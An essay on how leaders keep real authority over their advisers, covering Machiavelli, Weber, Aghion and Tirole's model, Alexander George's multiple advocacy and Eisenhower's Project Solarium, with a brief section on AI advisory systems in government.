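# Multiple advocacy and competing advisers as safeguards of a decision-maker's control

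## What it means for a leader to choose and not merely ratify

Presidents, prime ministers and company heads decide many matters they have not studied. Their advisers study these matters, draw up the options and recommend one, and the leader signs. The law may give the decision to the leader, but he does little more than ratify their choice if he cannot judge, change or refuse the recommendation. One proposed remedy is multiple advocacy, Alexander George's design for managed debate among advisers in front of the decision-maker. Others are devil's advocates (people assigned to argue against the favoured option), cabinets of political rivals, and separate teams that each argue for one strategy. All are based on the idea that a leader can learn from a disagreement between advisers what a single adviser would not tell him. More recently, researchers have tried the same idea with AI systems as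 the advisers.

### Rulers and their experts

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political writer, raised this worry in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, long before the research on it. He argues that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice, unless by luck he has handed all his affairs to a single very prudent man. Such a prince may be well governed for a while, but the man who governs for him will soon take the state away. The prince loses control of decisions, and then his office, even though the advice is good and the state runs well.

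Machiavelli warns that having several counsellors is no easy cure, because a prince who consults more than one will never get united counsels and will not know how to unite them. Translations differ on which princes he means. One English text has "a prince who is not inexperienced", which would extend the warning to capable rulers. LitCharts' *The Prince*, a study guide that quotes a different wording, applies it to a prince who is not himself wise. That reading fits the argument better, since the sentences just before are about the unwise prince, and the guide also has Machiavelli describing the able ruler as a "constant questioner". If it is right, Machiavelli thinks competing advice is useless only to a ruler who cannot weigh it.

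Max Weber, the German sociologist, saw the same difficulty in modern administration. In *Economy and Society* he compares a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. He thinks this is as true of parliaments and elected presidents as of kings. Absolute monarchs are in the weakest position because they depend on their officials for everything they know, whereas a constitutional king can also listen to the officials' public critics. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them.

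Weber writes that rulers responded by surrounding themselves with collegiate bodies, councils that sat continuously. In the developed form, the ruler chairs the council, the responsible experts submit papers examining the matter from every side, the other members give reasoned votes, and the council passes a resolution that the ruler accepts or rejects. He uses experts to keep one another in check, and hopes to get a full picture and be sure that nobody is pushing him into an arbitrary decision. He need not attend. Frederick William I of Prussia almost never sat with his ministers, but he strongly influenced the administration by working from their written submissions and putting his decisions in the margins.

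Weber did not think rivalry was enough by itself. The Russian tsar's ministries fought one another constantly and bombarded him with long memoranda, but he was still helpless. He had plenty of disagreement to draw on but apparently no way to turn it into a judgement of his own. Weber also listed friction, delay and compromises between colliding interests as drawbacks of collegiate work.

### Formal and real authority

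The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model on Weber's observation. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but he will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than he does and their aims are not too far apart.

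In the model, a leader and a subordinate who advises him face several possible projects that look identical at the start. Some are so bad that neither person would pick a project blindly. Each then investigates and learns either the value of every project or nothing. The leader learns the values with probability E and the adviser with probability e. If the leader has learned them, he picks his own favourite, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser has learned them, he proposes his own favourite and the leader approves it, because a proposal from someone who partly shares the leader's aims is better than a blind guess or no project. If neither has learned anything, they undertake no project.

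The adviser therefore decides, in effect, whenever the leader's inquiry fails and his own succeeds. If the two inquiries succeed or fail independently, this happens with probability (1−E)e. The table gives this probability for a fairly well-informed leader with a decent adviser, and for a leader who has little time and an adviser who knows nearly everything.

| | E = 0.6, e = 0.7 | E = 0.1, e = 0.99 |
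|---|---|---|
| Leader decides: E | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Adviser in effect decides: (1−E)e | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| No project: (1−E)(1−e) | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The leader has the same legal powers in both columns. Most of the difference comes from his ignorance rather than the adviser's brilliance. If E had stayed at 0.6 while e rose to 0.99, the adviser would have decided in only 40 per cent of cases.

Unfortunately, E is unlikely to stay the same. Suppose the leader's favourite project is worth B to him, and he can expect a fraction α of B from the adviser's favourite. α then measures how far the adviser serves the leader's aims, and the leader gains (1−αe)B by studying the matter himself. With α at 0.9, this gain is 0.37B if the adviser has e = 0.7, but only 0.11B if e = 0.99. A very good and mostly loyal adviser therefore takes away most of the leader's reason to check. Overload has a similar effect,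 since it makes each question more burdensome to study. Urgency does too. Aghion and Tirole show that the less time a decision allows, the more likely the superior is to approve the proposal after a cursory look.

The adviser also influences this, because he can make the leader's inquiry easier or harder. Let β be the fraction of the adviser's best outcome that he can expect when the leader picks the leader's own favourite. If the leader keeps the right to decide, the adviser gains from helping him learn only if β is greater than e. An adviser with e = 0.99 would want a better-informed leader only if the two agreed almost perfectly. Weber observed that officials keep their knowledge secret to preserve their superiority, and the inequality gives a reason why the best informed might be the most secretive.

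An ignorant leader can still have some power. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify at no cost, from soft information, which he can treat only as a suggestion. Suppose the leader knows that one of the serious options would do him real harm but does not know which. He can refuse to approve anything until the adviser uses hard information to show him which option that is. He still cannot pick his favourite, but his right of refusal lets him rule out the worst outcome. This works only if he can verify what the adviser shows him and can accept the consequences of refusing.

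### Control and quality

In the model, keeping control does not guarantee that a leader will decide better. The leader's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of his own effort, is EB + (1−E)eαB. If B is 1 and α is 0.95, the busy leader with E = 0.1 and e = 0.99 makes only one decision in ten himself, yet can expect a benefit of 0.95, which is close to the best possible.

Suppose a safeguard obliges the leader to study more, so that E rises to 0.3. In the model, an adviser who expects more interference puts in less effort because his work determines the result less often, so suppose e falls to 0.5. (Both figures are illustrative, but the direction of the adviser's response follows from the model.) The leader now decides three times as often as before and the adviser's share drops from 0.89 to 0.35, but the leader's expected benefit falls by a third, to 0.63.

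When the adviser is less loyal (α = 0.2), the same change raises the leader's expected benefit from 0.28 to 0.37. The case for a safeguard therefore depends heavily on how far the adviser shares the leader's aims, and a leader who cannot judge the advice will have trouble judging that too. Machiavelli's prince, who is in this position, is well governed as long as his counsellor wishes him well but has no protection once that changes.

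The model overstates leaders' understanding by assuming that a leader who learns anything learns everything, and that he never overrules an adviser by mistake. Real leaders can believe they understand a question when they do not, and a procedure that encourages them to overrule their advisers will sometimes lead them to reject sound advice. Evidence that a leader made a decision himself is therefore not evidence that it was a good one, and the outcome does not show whether he made it.

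### Five questions

Nobody can read E and e off the minutes of a meeting. Minutes, memoirs and experimental data can, however, answer plainer questions about who held real authority:

1. Who set the options?
2. Could the leader check the advisers' claims?
3. Did real disagreement survive until the choice?
4. Did the leader change an option or go against the strongest adviser?
5. Could he have refused them all at a tolerable cost?

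The question about options covers who decides what the options are, which the model leaves out. In the model, the projects are given, and a leader who becomes informed sees all of them. In a government, somebody writes the list, and that person has agenda power, the influence that comes from controlling which options reach the leader and in what form. A leader can understand three options perfectly and still be choosing only among those his staff preferred.

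A leader can check a claim if he has the evidence and the time and knowledge to use it. A rival adviser with a motive to find the error may do some of the checking for him. This is the main benefit competing advice can offer, but it disappears if the rivals all rely on the same faulty source or settle their differences before the meeting. In the second case, the leader hears a single recommendation with several names attached and may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

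Overruling is the most visible sign that a leader is in charge, and Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their agents as one measure of real authority. They add that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, because agents don't make proposals they expect to be refused. A leader who never overrules anyone may be a figurehead, may have studied the proposals and agreed, or may be so firmly in control that nobody brings him anything he would reject. Approving a proposal without examining it can also be a choice. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the conduct of a superior who deliberately leaves minor matters to others and steps in on important ones.

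Being able to refuse every option matters because the other safeguards depend on it. A leader may hear an honest debate over options that he finds uniformly bad. If a deadline, a threatened resignation or the lack of any other source of advice makes it ruinous to send the advisers away, he can only pick the least bad one. The harm that refusing would do is also easy to overlook, because a refusal too harmful to make never appears in the record.

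### AI advice at the head of government

AI systems make these questions practical because they can easily raise e while a leader's own time stays as scarce as before, which moves him towards the right-hand column of the table. The United Arab Emirates has gone a long way in this direction. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports the prime minister's announcement in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* later described the system as an advisory member of all federal entity boards from that month. On 2 September 2026, the Cabinet approved a further system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026) describes it as 32 specialised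 AI advisers that analyse policies and laws, assess their impact and make recommendations to ministers around the clock. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system will connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions and present final recommendations on each subject. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that the Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing decisions that day, with speed among its aims. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), participants in a national AI programme expect the adviser to support ministers without replacing human judgement, and one of them calls for rules on transparency, validation and accountability. Formal authority therefore stays with the ministers, but real authority depends on whether a minister with a full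 agenda can test a final recommendation and send it back. Because the 32 specialists divide the work among themselves, they do not necessarily give him a second opinion on any part of it.

Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, expects something similar for the United States. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he sketches a central system for the president's own use, fed by separate AI agents. Developers could arrange the agents by department (State, Defense, Treasury) or by function, with one agent for briefings, one for legal analysis and one for red teaming (attacking a plan to find its weaknesses). He prefers several agents to one mainly because an error by any one of them would do less damage and auditors could see which agent did what. He assumes that the president would use the system alongside other advice, but he also asks what would follow if a president began to defer to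 it, and whether Article II of the Constitution obliges the president to keep an independent judgement. Such deference is plausible. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 per cent of senior executives said that AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned.

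## Alexander George's design for managed debate among advisers

Government departments disagree about policy whether or not the president wants them to. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, Alexander George (1972), a political scientist at Stanford University, proposed that presidents turn these disagreements into a balanced debate, listen to it and then decide. George notes that a State Department task force had already complained in 1970 that the department had no system for exposing its policies to an adversary view.

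In Aghion and Tirole's terms, George's design is meant to raise E, the leader's chance of learning what he needs to know, without making him do the research himself.

### What the president must do

George gives the president three tasks. The president must make sure somebody argues for each interesting option, and bring in people from outside the government if nobody inside will do it. He must make up for differences in the advocates' resources. He must also catch faults in the process before they affect his choice.

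Unequal resources among advisers are easy to miss because a debate can be one-sided even when every option has an advocate. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, explains that George thought White House staff needed similar intellectual and bureaucratic resources as well as differing views. George counts access to the president, the president's trust, and allies in Congress or the media among an adviser's advantages. Officials who will have to carry out the policy also have more say than those who will not. A president who sets up a planning group should therefore check that each agency has a representative with the weight, competence and persuasive skill to compete in the debate.

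An orderly debate can favour one side, as it did in Harry Truman's National Security Council (NSC), the body in which the president meets his senior foreign-policy and defence officials. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, praised him for bringing something like the adversary process of a law court into its meetings. George points out that this arrangement suited Acheson, because Truman relied on his knowledge of foreign affairs. Acheson was much more critical of the informal committee that advised John F. Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, where he had less influence.

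George also wants people who aren't defending an option to test the advocates' claims. A competent analytical staff that reports directly to the president can restrain partisan analysis, and generalists can ask the naive questions that experts don't ask one another. George doubts that the chief decision-maker can cross-examine specialists adequately himself, so the design does not rely on him to do it. Multiple advocacy also takes time, and George concedes that crises strain it just when a president most needs a balanced look at his options.

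The president makes the final choice, and the group does not vote. Conflict can help a group solve a problem, but severe conflict can stop it from agreeing. Joseph Bower encountered this difficulty in a 1965 experiment with 58 simulated budget committees, each made up of three Harvard business students. The committees had to decide unanimously or by majority. George conjectured that a leader who decides after hearing the argument could keep the benefit of conflict and avoid the deadlock, but Bower had not tested that rule.

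### Bargaining and central control

George calls multiple advocacy a "mixed system" because it combines central management with rivalry between departments. Without central management, officials bargain with one another. Charles Lindblom, who saw advantages in such bargaining, called it partisan mutual adjustment, in which each official or agency adapts to what the others do, sometimes without communicating with them or even knowing who they are. But the policy analyst Henry Rowen observed that the strongest bargainer may not be the best informed.

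George reasoned that officials also bargain with one another before the president hears anything, because they dislike uncertainty and want to protect their status and their control of their organisations (Renshon and Renshon, 2008, *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*). Fewer options then reach the president, and he is likely to face a group already committed to an outcome.

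A president can instead concentrate the work in his own staff, as Richard Nixon did when he reorganised the NSC. Renshon and Renshon accept that this reduced the harm from advance bargaining, but they warn that the more a president centralises, the more his own biases affect the result. George also saw limits in the way Nixon's system searched for "pure" options without advocates. People have little reason to find the best case for an option that nobody holds, and a staff that drafts the whole list has agenda power over all of it. In George's design, the departments keep making their own arguments and the president's staff referees them.

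### How the process goes wrong

George identified nine types of malfunction by studying American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation. A malfunction, as he defines it, is a failure of the process to do some part of what rational decision-making requires, such as searching for options or comparing them. He leaves psychological explanations aside. He admits that his cases are a special class of decision, and that a broader set would better show where the theory applies.

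In several of these failures, the president ratifies a course instead of choosing one. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American officials saw the attack in a way that left little to discuss. George cites two scholars of the decision, who point out that how officials define a situation can rule out every course but one. Even the diplomat George Kennan, who hesitated over ground troops, believed that the United States had to repel the attack. A president in this position may feel he is choosing when he has only one option.

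That November, General Douglas MacArthur's forces were advancing towards the Chinese border. Early in the month, Acheson and other senior advisers feared Chinese involvement and considered whether MacArthur needed new orders, but did nothing to get them changed. Then the Chinese broke off contact and the advisers grew less anxious. On 21 November Acheson said that the orders should stand until MacArthur had tried his offensive. Within days the Chinese attacked in full force. Truman had the authority to change the orders, but the advisers who had seen a reason to do so had not pressed him.

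Relying on one source of information can have a similar effect. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson intervened in the Dominican Republic during a revolt. George found that the administration did not consciously try to develop another source of information on events there until 29 April, when it was already carrying out the decision to intervene openly.

The most direct way for a president to end up merely ratifying his advisers' choice is for them to agree before he hears them. James Thomson, a former official, claimed that Johnson's advisers converged on bombing North Vietnam even though he had asked for all the options. George also mentions sources suggesting that Johnson had told them more than once that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. If Thomson is right, the advisers narrowed the choice and Johnson ratified it, but if the other sources are right, Johnson produced the agreement himself, because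 the advisers offered what they knew he wanted.

George cites several observers who had noticed officials padding their papers with "straw man" options. A president who receives a long list with only one serious proposal is in much the same position as one who receives a single recommendation.

In 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower heard a real debate over whether to intervene in Indochina. Admiral Arthur Radford proposed air strikes to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, General Matthew Ridgway strongly opposed intervention, and Eisenhower himself decided against it. George calls the advocacy in this case unusually vigorous and effective, but adds that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what he said. Ridgway was preparing a detailed study but seems to have submitted it only after Eisenhower had decided.

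The same leader can run a bad process and then a good one. Two of George's students compared Kennedy's conduct with nine principles for leading a problem-solving group, including protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution after the group has found one. They found that he broke most of the principles before the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, but followed them in the missile crisis the next year.

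### The custodian

George wanted to make the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, now known as the national security adviser, the custodian of the process, responsible for spotting and correcting such faults. The custodian would not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policy in public, guard the president's personal power, or carry out decisions already taken, because each of these jobs could give him a reason to tilt the debate. For example, an official who has just defended a policy on television will not be eager to find a capable critic of it.

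George's model was Robert Cutler, who held the post under Eisenhower. A former NSC staff member recalled that Eisenhower's special assistants, with one exception, were neither experts in foreign affairs or defence nor independent sources of advice.

McGeorge Bundy, who served Kennedy and Johnson, found it harder to stay neutral, for example over the Multilateral Force, a plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet. According to one account George cites, Bundy stepped in to protect Johnson's options when the plan's supporters were pressing for a decision. According to others, he secretly opposed the plan and had been waiting for the right moment to act. Johnson would have seen much the same behavior either way, so a president who relies on a custodian also needs some way of checking him.

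Later presidents have mostly not followed George's rule. According to the White House Transition Project's *National Security Advisor* (2024), national security advisers have become the president's most important source of advice on foreign and national security policy, and they almost always play a major role in organising how the administration makes it. Pfiffner describes a looser standard, under which a neutral broker may give the president his own opinion as long as he presents everyone else's fairly. If other officials doubt his fairness, they find back channels to the president.

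### Destler's objections

In *Multiple Advocacy*, published alongside George's article, Destler (1972) described what he saw as the design's limits and drawbacks. His main objection was that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but had paid very little attention to how anyone would get the leverage to play it. A custodian may have to tell a cabinet secretary that his argument is flawed, or bring in an outsider to argue against him. Destler did not find Cutler's example reassuring, because Cutler seemed to have far less influence than the role would require. The problem is fundamental because officials often gain influence when the president values their views on policy, and George's custodian is not supposed to offer any.

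Another problem is that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between the people who gave it. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, whom Destler quotes, expected a president to be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who had staked his prestige on an issue, partly to spare the officer's feelings and partly to keep him useful and credible. A debate in front of the president could therefore give him better reasons to overrule an adviser but also make it harder to do so.

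Destler was also concerned with how decisions are carried out. He quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's special assistant, who dismissed the idea that officials consistently follow a presidential order and said he spent considerable time making sure they did. George's rules would bar the custodian from this work, so someone else the president trusted would have to do it. Destler preferred a team of senior State Department officials under the secretary of state.

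George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, answered the charge about the limits and costs of multiple advocacy with more cases. He had already argued that it played a useful role over Indochina, the Multilateral Force and the missile crisis. He now added the Formosa Straits crisis of 1954–55, the Quemoy crisis of 1958 and the Laos crisis of 1961, in which it appeared to have helped prevent questionable choices. He also complained that Destler had overlooked the costs of the existing system, which was highly centralised, gave the special assistant conflicting roles, and risked closing off foreign policy and strengthening the president against Congress.

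These replies strengthen George's case that debate is worth its drawbacks. His point about conflicting roles also applies to implementation, because an official who enforces old decisions may resist reopening them. The cases are less helpful for judging a custodian's leverage. A president who wants a debate lends his authority to whoever runs it, so its success does not show that a custodian could run one without that support. Sorensen's problem remains, although it would arise in any system where a president can see which of his cabinet officers he is overruling.

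### The Carter years

Jimmy Carter may have come closest to the design in his first two years as president. In a 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested the design on four issues from that period: the proposals for deep cuts in the SALT II arms talks with the Soviet Union, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran.

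Moens found the basic principles sound but disagreed with several of the rules. He found that the process did not produce multiple options when the advisers already held similar views, and that the custodian could improve it in those cases by joining the debate, which George had forbidden. Moens also saw no need for a strict ban on diplomacy and public speaking by the custodian. He instead blamed the system's breakdown on the custodian's disregard for the free flow of information and open participation among the advisers.

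The custodian was Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, Moens (1990) uses the same four issues to trace Brzezinski's change from broker to advocate, so it is hard to be sure that Moens has separated the harmless part of Brzezinski's behaviour from the harmful part. George wanted to keep the roles of custodian and advocate apart because someone who argues for an option has a motive to control what his rivals know and which meetings they attend. Four cases from one administration, all with the same custodian, cannot settle whether the advocacy led to the obstruction.

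Moens recommends that a president insist on a reasonable range of opinion when appointing advisers. The national security adviser may then join the debate to widen the options, but should not do so routinely, and the president must insist on hearing about every policy debate among his advisers. These changes put much of the burden back on the president. He has to know enough about a field to recognise a narrow range of opinion in it, and to find out about arguments that his staff may prefer to settle without him.

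### Three decades of research

George and Stern (2002), in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, reviewed the research in political science and psychology since George's original proposal. They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved policy-making and uncovered avoidable errors. They also found that devil's advocates helped somewhat against conformity, despite serious difficulties in using them. But presidents had applied multiple advocacy unevenly, which made it hard to evaluate. These conclusions are encouraging, though George was assessing his own idea.

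George and Stern warn against destructive conflict as well as excessive conformity. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* likewise places good decision-making towards the middle of a range from group conformity to group disunity. George also became less insistent on a full debate. Renshon and Renshon quote him in 1997 as accepting that a sound decision does not always need a thorough review of information and options. His example was Kennedy, who steered discussion during the missile crisis away from an accommodating response he had already rejected after careful analysis.

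### Does a better process lead to better outcomes?

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied the link between decision process and outcome in 19 crises that US presidents handled after the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making in each crisis, and outside experts rated the effects on American vital interests and on international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to turn out worse for the United States and were more likely to increase international conflict.

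The measurements are open to question. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) reexamined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, and found serious problems in the study, which he attributed mainly to sources that new evidence had shown to be incomplete. Coders probably had even less evidence for some of the other crises.

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a close-knit group under pressure stops examining its assumptions. In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow (1996) identified five conditions associated with faulty handling of information: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated view of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure towards uniformity. Similarity among members did not correlate with faulty decisions. The first two conditions fit George's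 view that someone has to run the process impartially and by rule.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They used case-study materials to code each decision for the situation (such as stress and time pressure), the structure of the group, and its handling of information. They surveyed 21 foreign-policy experts to score the outcomes, and used regression to relate the three factors to those scores. Group structure and information handling were significantly related to outcomes for national interests and for the level of conflict, while the situation mattered very little. Schafer and Crichlow later extended the work to 39 cases across nine administrations in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, and again concluded that process affects outcomes.

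These findings make it less likely that stress or haste simply spoils both the process and the result. But an able president might both run good meetings and handle allies, generals and enemies well, so his ability could produce part of the correlation. Hindsight could also bias the coding, because coders rely on accounts by people who usually know the outcome, and a historian explaining a disaster will look harder for faults in the meetings that led to it. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, also cites critics who think groupthink theory is seriously flawed or want to replace it with a more general model.

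Even if good process did cause better outcomes, that would not show that multiple advocacy keeps control with the leader. A central staff could do everything that counts as good process in these studies while the president merely ratified the result.

### When the design protects the leader

Multiple advocacy helps most with two of the five questions about real authority, those about checking claims and preserving disagreement, at least when the rivals have separate sources of information. It gives the president less secure control over the set of options, because advocates write most of it and he depends on the custodian, or on having appointed people who disagree, to supply what they leave out. He may then have good grounds for overruling his strongest adviser, but he will still face the consequences Sorensen described. The design helps least with refusing every option, because a better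 debate does not extend a deadline or make it safe to do nothing.

George's design depends on a president who wants to hear the debate. Eisenhower did, and in 1953 he had teams argue for rival strategies in Project Solarium. He told an interviewer that the only way he knew to be sure he had done his best was to get the responsible people in front of him and listen to them argue. Johnson, by contrast, wanted an end to divisions of opinion over Vietnam, according to a memorandum by his director of central intelligence, John McCone. According to a study comparing the two presidents, which Pfiffner cites, Johnson's approach discouraged open exchange but did not shut off all disagreement.

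Some presidents may be unable to use a debate among their advisers. Renshon and Renshon recall George's description of how conflicting advice almost paralysed William Howard Taft, rather like Machiavelli's prince who cannot reconcile the advice he receives. Mitchell, in *Building Effective Advisory System*, found that presidents rarely change their way of taking advice once they have set it up. A neutral custodian can bring disagreement to a president who is willing to listen, but the custodian works for the president and cannot make him hold the debate.

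## Project Solarium, 1953

In 1953, during his first months in office, President Eisenhower had three teams prepare rival strategies towards the Soviet Union and argue for them in front of him. No custodian had to persuade him to hold the debate. The exercise became known as Project Solarium, after the White House room where it began. The organisers gave each team its strategy, whereas the advocates in George's multiple advocacy bring their own.

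Eisenhower and his advisers were unhappy with the policy they had inherited from Truman. Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025) write in *Project Solarium*, a study from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, that the policy assumed defence spending would keep rising and was mainly a military strategy that neglected the effects on the rest of government and society. Defence cost $45 billion in 1952, or 68 per cent of all federal spending.

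### Setting up the exercise

Accounts differ on who thought of Project Solarium. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023), a history of how people have interpreted the project, reports Robert Cutler's claim in his memoirs that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sketched three alternatives, and that Cutler and two other officials suggested the teams. *How Should the United States Confront Soviet Communist Expansionism*, a teaching booklet from the George H.W. Bush Library, credits Eisenhower with the idea of teams. Cutler was giving himself part of the credit, but he is probably right about Dulles. The National Archives holds a record of the 8 May conversation, *Solarium Project, Principal Points Made by Secretary of State John Foster Dulles* (1953).

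The next day, on Eisenhower's instructions, Cutler wrote a plan, which Smith and colleagues reprint. A panel of about five people would write precise terms for each alternative. A separate task force would then work up each one as a lawyer prepares a case for court. Each case would have to cover the costs in manpower, money and casualties, the timetable, relations with allies, and what to do with any territory won. General James Doolittle led the panel at Eisenhower's suggestion.

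In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Eisenhower (1953) asked for the departments' help and attached a list of proposed members. George Kennan would lead Task Force A, which was to argue for containment, the policy he had formulated under Truman. Philip Mosely, a Columbia University expert on Russia, was listed as leader of Task Force B, and John McCloy as leader of Task Force C. But Major General James McCormack ended up leading B, with Mosely as a member, and Vice Admiral Richard Conolly led C. Eisenhower approved the list and, according to Cutler's memoirs, suggested some of the names himself.

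The seven-member teams worked at the National War College in Washington from about 10 June until mid-July. To keep the project secret, the organisers planned to tell the experts they consulted that it was a college exercise. Smith and colleagues write that the teams started from the same documents and briefings but worked in isolation. However, the plan attached to Eisenhower's memorandum provided for frequent joint sessions, and the document list for *United States National Security Policy* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* includes notes from one on 26 June. The teams probably knew their rivals' arguments well before the president heard them.

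### What the three teams argued

Lay's 1953 *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* gives the fullest short account of the three cases, in summaries that the NSC staff wrote and representatives of the teams approved.

Task Force A had to argue for keeping strong forces over a long period, building up America's allies and exploiting Soviet weaknesses without materially increasing the risk of general war. Its terms included the assumption that time was on the American side. The team went well beyond stopping Soviet expansion, though its position is usually called containment. It concluded that the United States could now take the "strategic offensive" and wanted to shrink the area under Soviet control, starting with Eastern Europe.

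Germany was central to this plan. The United States would offer to negotiate a reunified, independent Germany with its own conventional forces. Foreign troops would leave the country or at least withdraw into enclaves that could be supplied by sea. The team hoped this would lead to the first major rollback of Soviet power in Eastern Europe. A was thus relying on more than economic aid and trade to push communism back. The Bush Library's booklet, which lists those two among A's proposals, objects that they would do nothing to achieve this.

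Task Force B had to argue for drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and warning that any military advance across it would mean general war. It looked for a shorter line that would protect only the areas vital to American security, but every line it considered gave up important bases or industrial regions. It therefore drew the line along the bloc's existing borders. The warning covered only unmistakable armed aggression. If local communists seized power in a country on the American side, the United States would decide at the time what to do.

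B also altered its assignment. A project outline that the George H.W. Bush Library quotes envisioned sealing off the communist countries and dividing the world in two. B rejected this "Two Worlds Concept" as undesirable and impractical. The team presented its warning as support for existing policy and was willing to accept many of the other teams' proposals.

Task Force C had to argue for causing as much disruption and popular resistance as possible inside the Soviet bloc. It believed that the American position would worsen with time, because within five years the Soviet Union would be able to deal the United States a destructive blow. The team proposed covert action, propaganda and economic pressure, along with some military operations. For example, Chinese Nationalist forces would capture Hainan, and the United States would use atomic weapons in Korea if fighting resumed there. By 1965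 the team expected the satellite countries to be free, or so disaffected that they weakened Moscow. It also expected America's allies to oppose the policy, so it planned to reveal the full scope to them only gradually, as successes came.

The teams estimated the costs and the danger of war as follows.

| | Cost | Risk of general war |
|---|---|---|
| A | About $40 billion a year in the long run, perhaps more; above current budget plans during the build-up | Not high, and the policy would not increase it |
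| B | No long-term cut from present levels, but cheaper than any policy that accepts local wars | A clear warning would reduce it |
| C | About $60 billion a year in 1954 and 1955, falling below $45 billion by 1958 | Greater than under existing policy |

These are advocates' estimates of their own proposals. B's estimate depends heavily on whether Soviet leaders would believe that the United States would start a general war over, for example, an attack on a country in South Asia. C was the most candid about the danger, acknowledging a "substantial risk of general war" in its full report.

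None of the teams was assigned to find a cheaper policy, and all three thought the American economy could bear the burden. Task Force A wanted to keep taxes at their existing level or raise them. The teams' agreement about the economy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the project plan gave all three the same costing adviser.

### The presentation of 16 July

In *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President*, Cutler noted that Eisenhower wanted each team to have two hours on the day, with everyone holding their questions until the end so that the later teams did not lose time. Eisenhower also wanted as much time as possible for questions. The audience included the NSC, the military chiefs and the heads of the armed services' departments.

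In the discussion, Task Force A said it feared C's aggressive approach and asked what would replace the Soviet government if the United States won a war. It saw no group in Russia that could form a democratic government. Task Force A preferred to get Soviet forces back within Russia's traditional borders and then wait for the system to change. C thought the Soviet Union would never fall apart by itself but could be shaken apart.

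Eisenhower spoke after the questions, and Cutler recorded his main points in a memorandum attached to the *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1953). The president said he had never attended a better or more persuasively presented staff job, and that the similarities between the three cases mattered more than the differences. He thought the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, and he asked what the United States would do with Russia if it won. He also warned that asking a free people to give more than they want to over a long period requires more and more controls, until the country becomes a garrison state. He added that the United States had to persuade its allies because its forward bases were on their territory.

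William DeMarco, whom Smith and colleagues quote, writes that Eisenhower quickly ruled out any policy that cost too much, could not win allied support or increased the risk of general war. Cutler's memorandum does not record Eisenhower ruling anything out so explicitly, but his remarks in it suggest the same objections, most strongly to C.

Eisenhower then asked the teams to meet and combine the best features of their proposals into a single policy. They refused once he had left the room. Teams A and C in particular disagreed about what the Russians intended, and after six weeks together they knew that they could produce only a watered-down compromise. When Cutler reported this, the president seemed "very put out" and left Cutler to work out what to do.

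### From the three cases to NSC 162/2

Cutler had the NSC staff summarise the presentations so that the Council could discuss them on 30 July and then tell its Planning Board, which Cutler oversaw, which areas needed recommendations. The work led to NSC 162/2, a top-secret statement of national security policy dated 30 October 1953. As Smith and colleagues summarise it, the document set out the basic problem of meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the economy or undermining American values and institutions, and called for the country to have the strength it needed at the lowest feasible cost. According to Hudson, many scholars see the document as the core of Eisenhower's "New Look", a strategy that relied on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper than large conventional forces.

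The journalist Charles Murphy, who first revealed the project in *Fortune* magazine in 1956, thought the result combined A and B, continuing containment and adding a few alliances to fill the gaps. In a 1962 study, the political scientist Glenn Snyder saw containment with a slight move towards B. He found nothing of C, and took this as the end of the "liberation" policy on which the Republicans had campaigned in 1952. Both wrote while the project was still secret and relied on sources they did not name.

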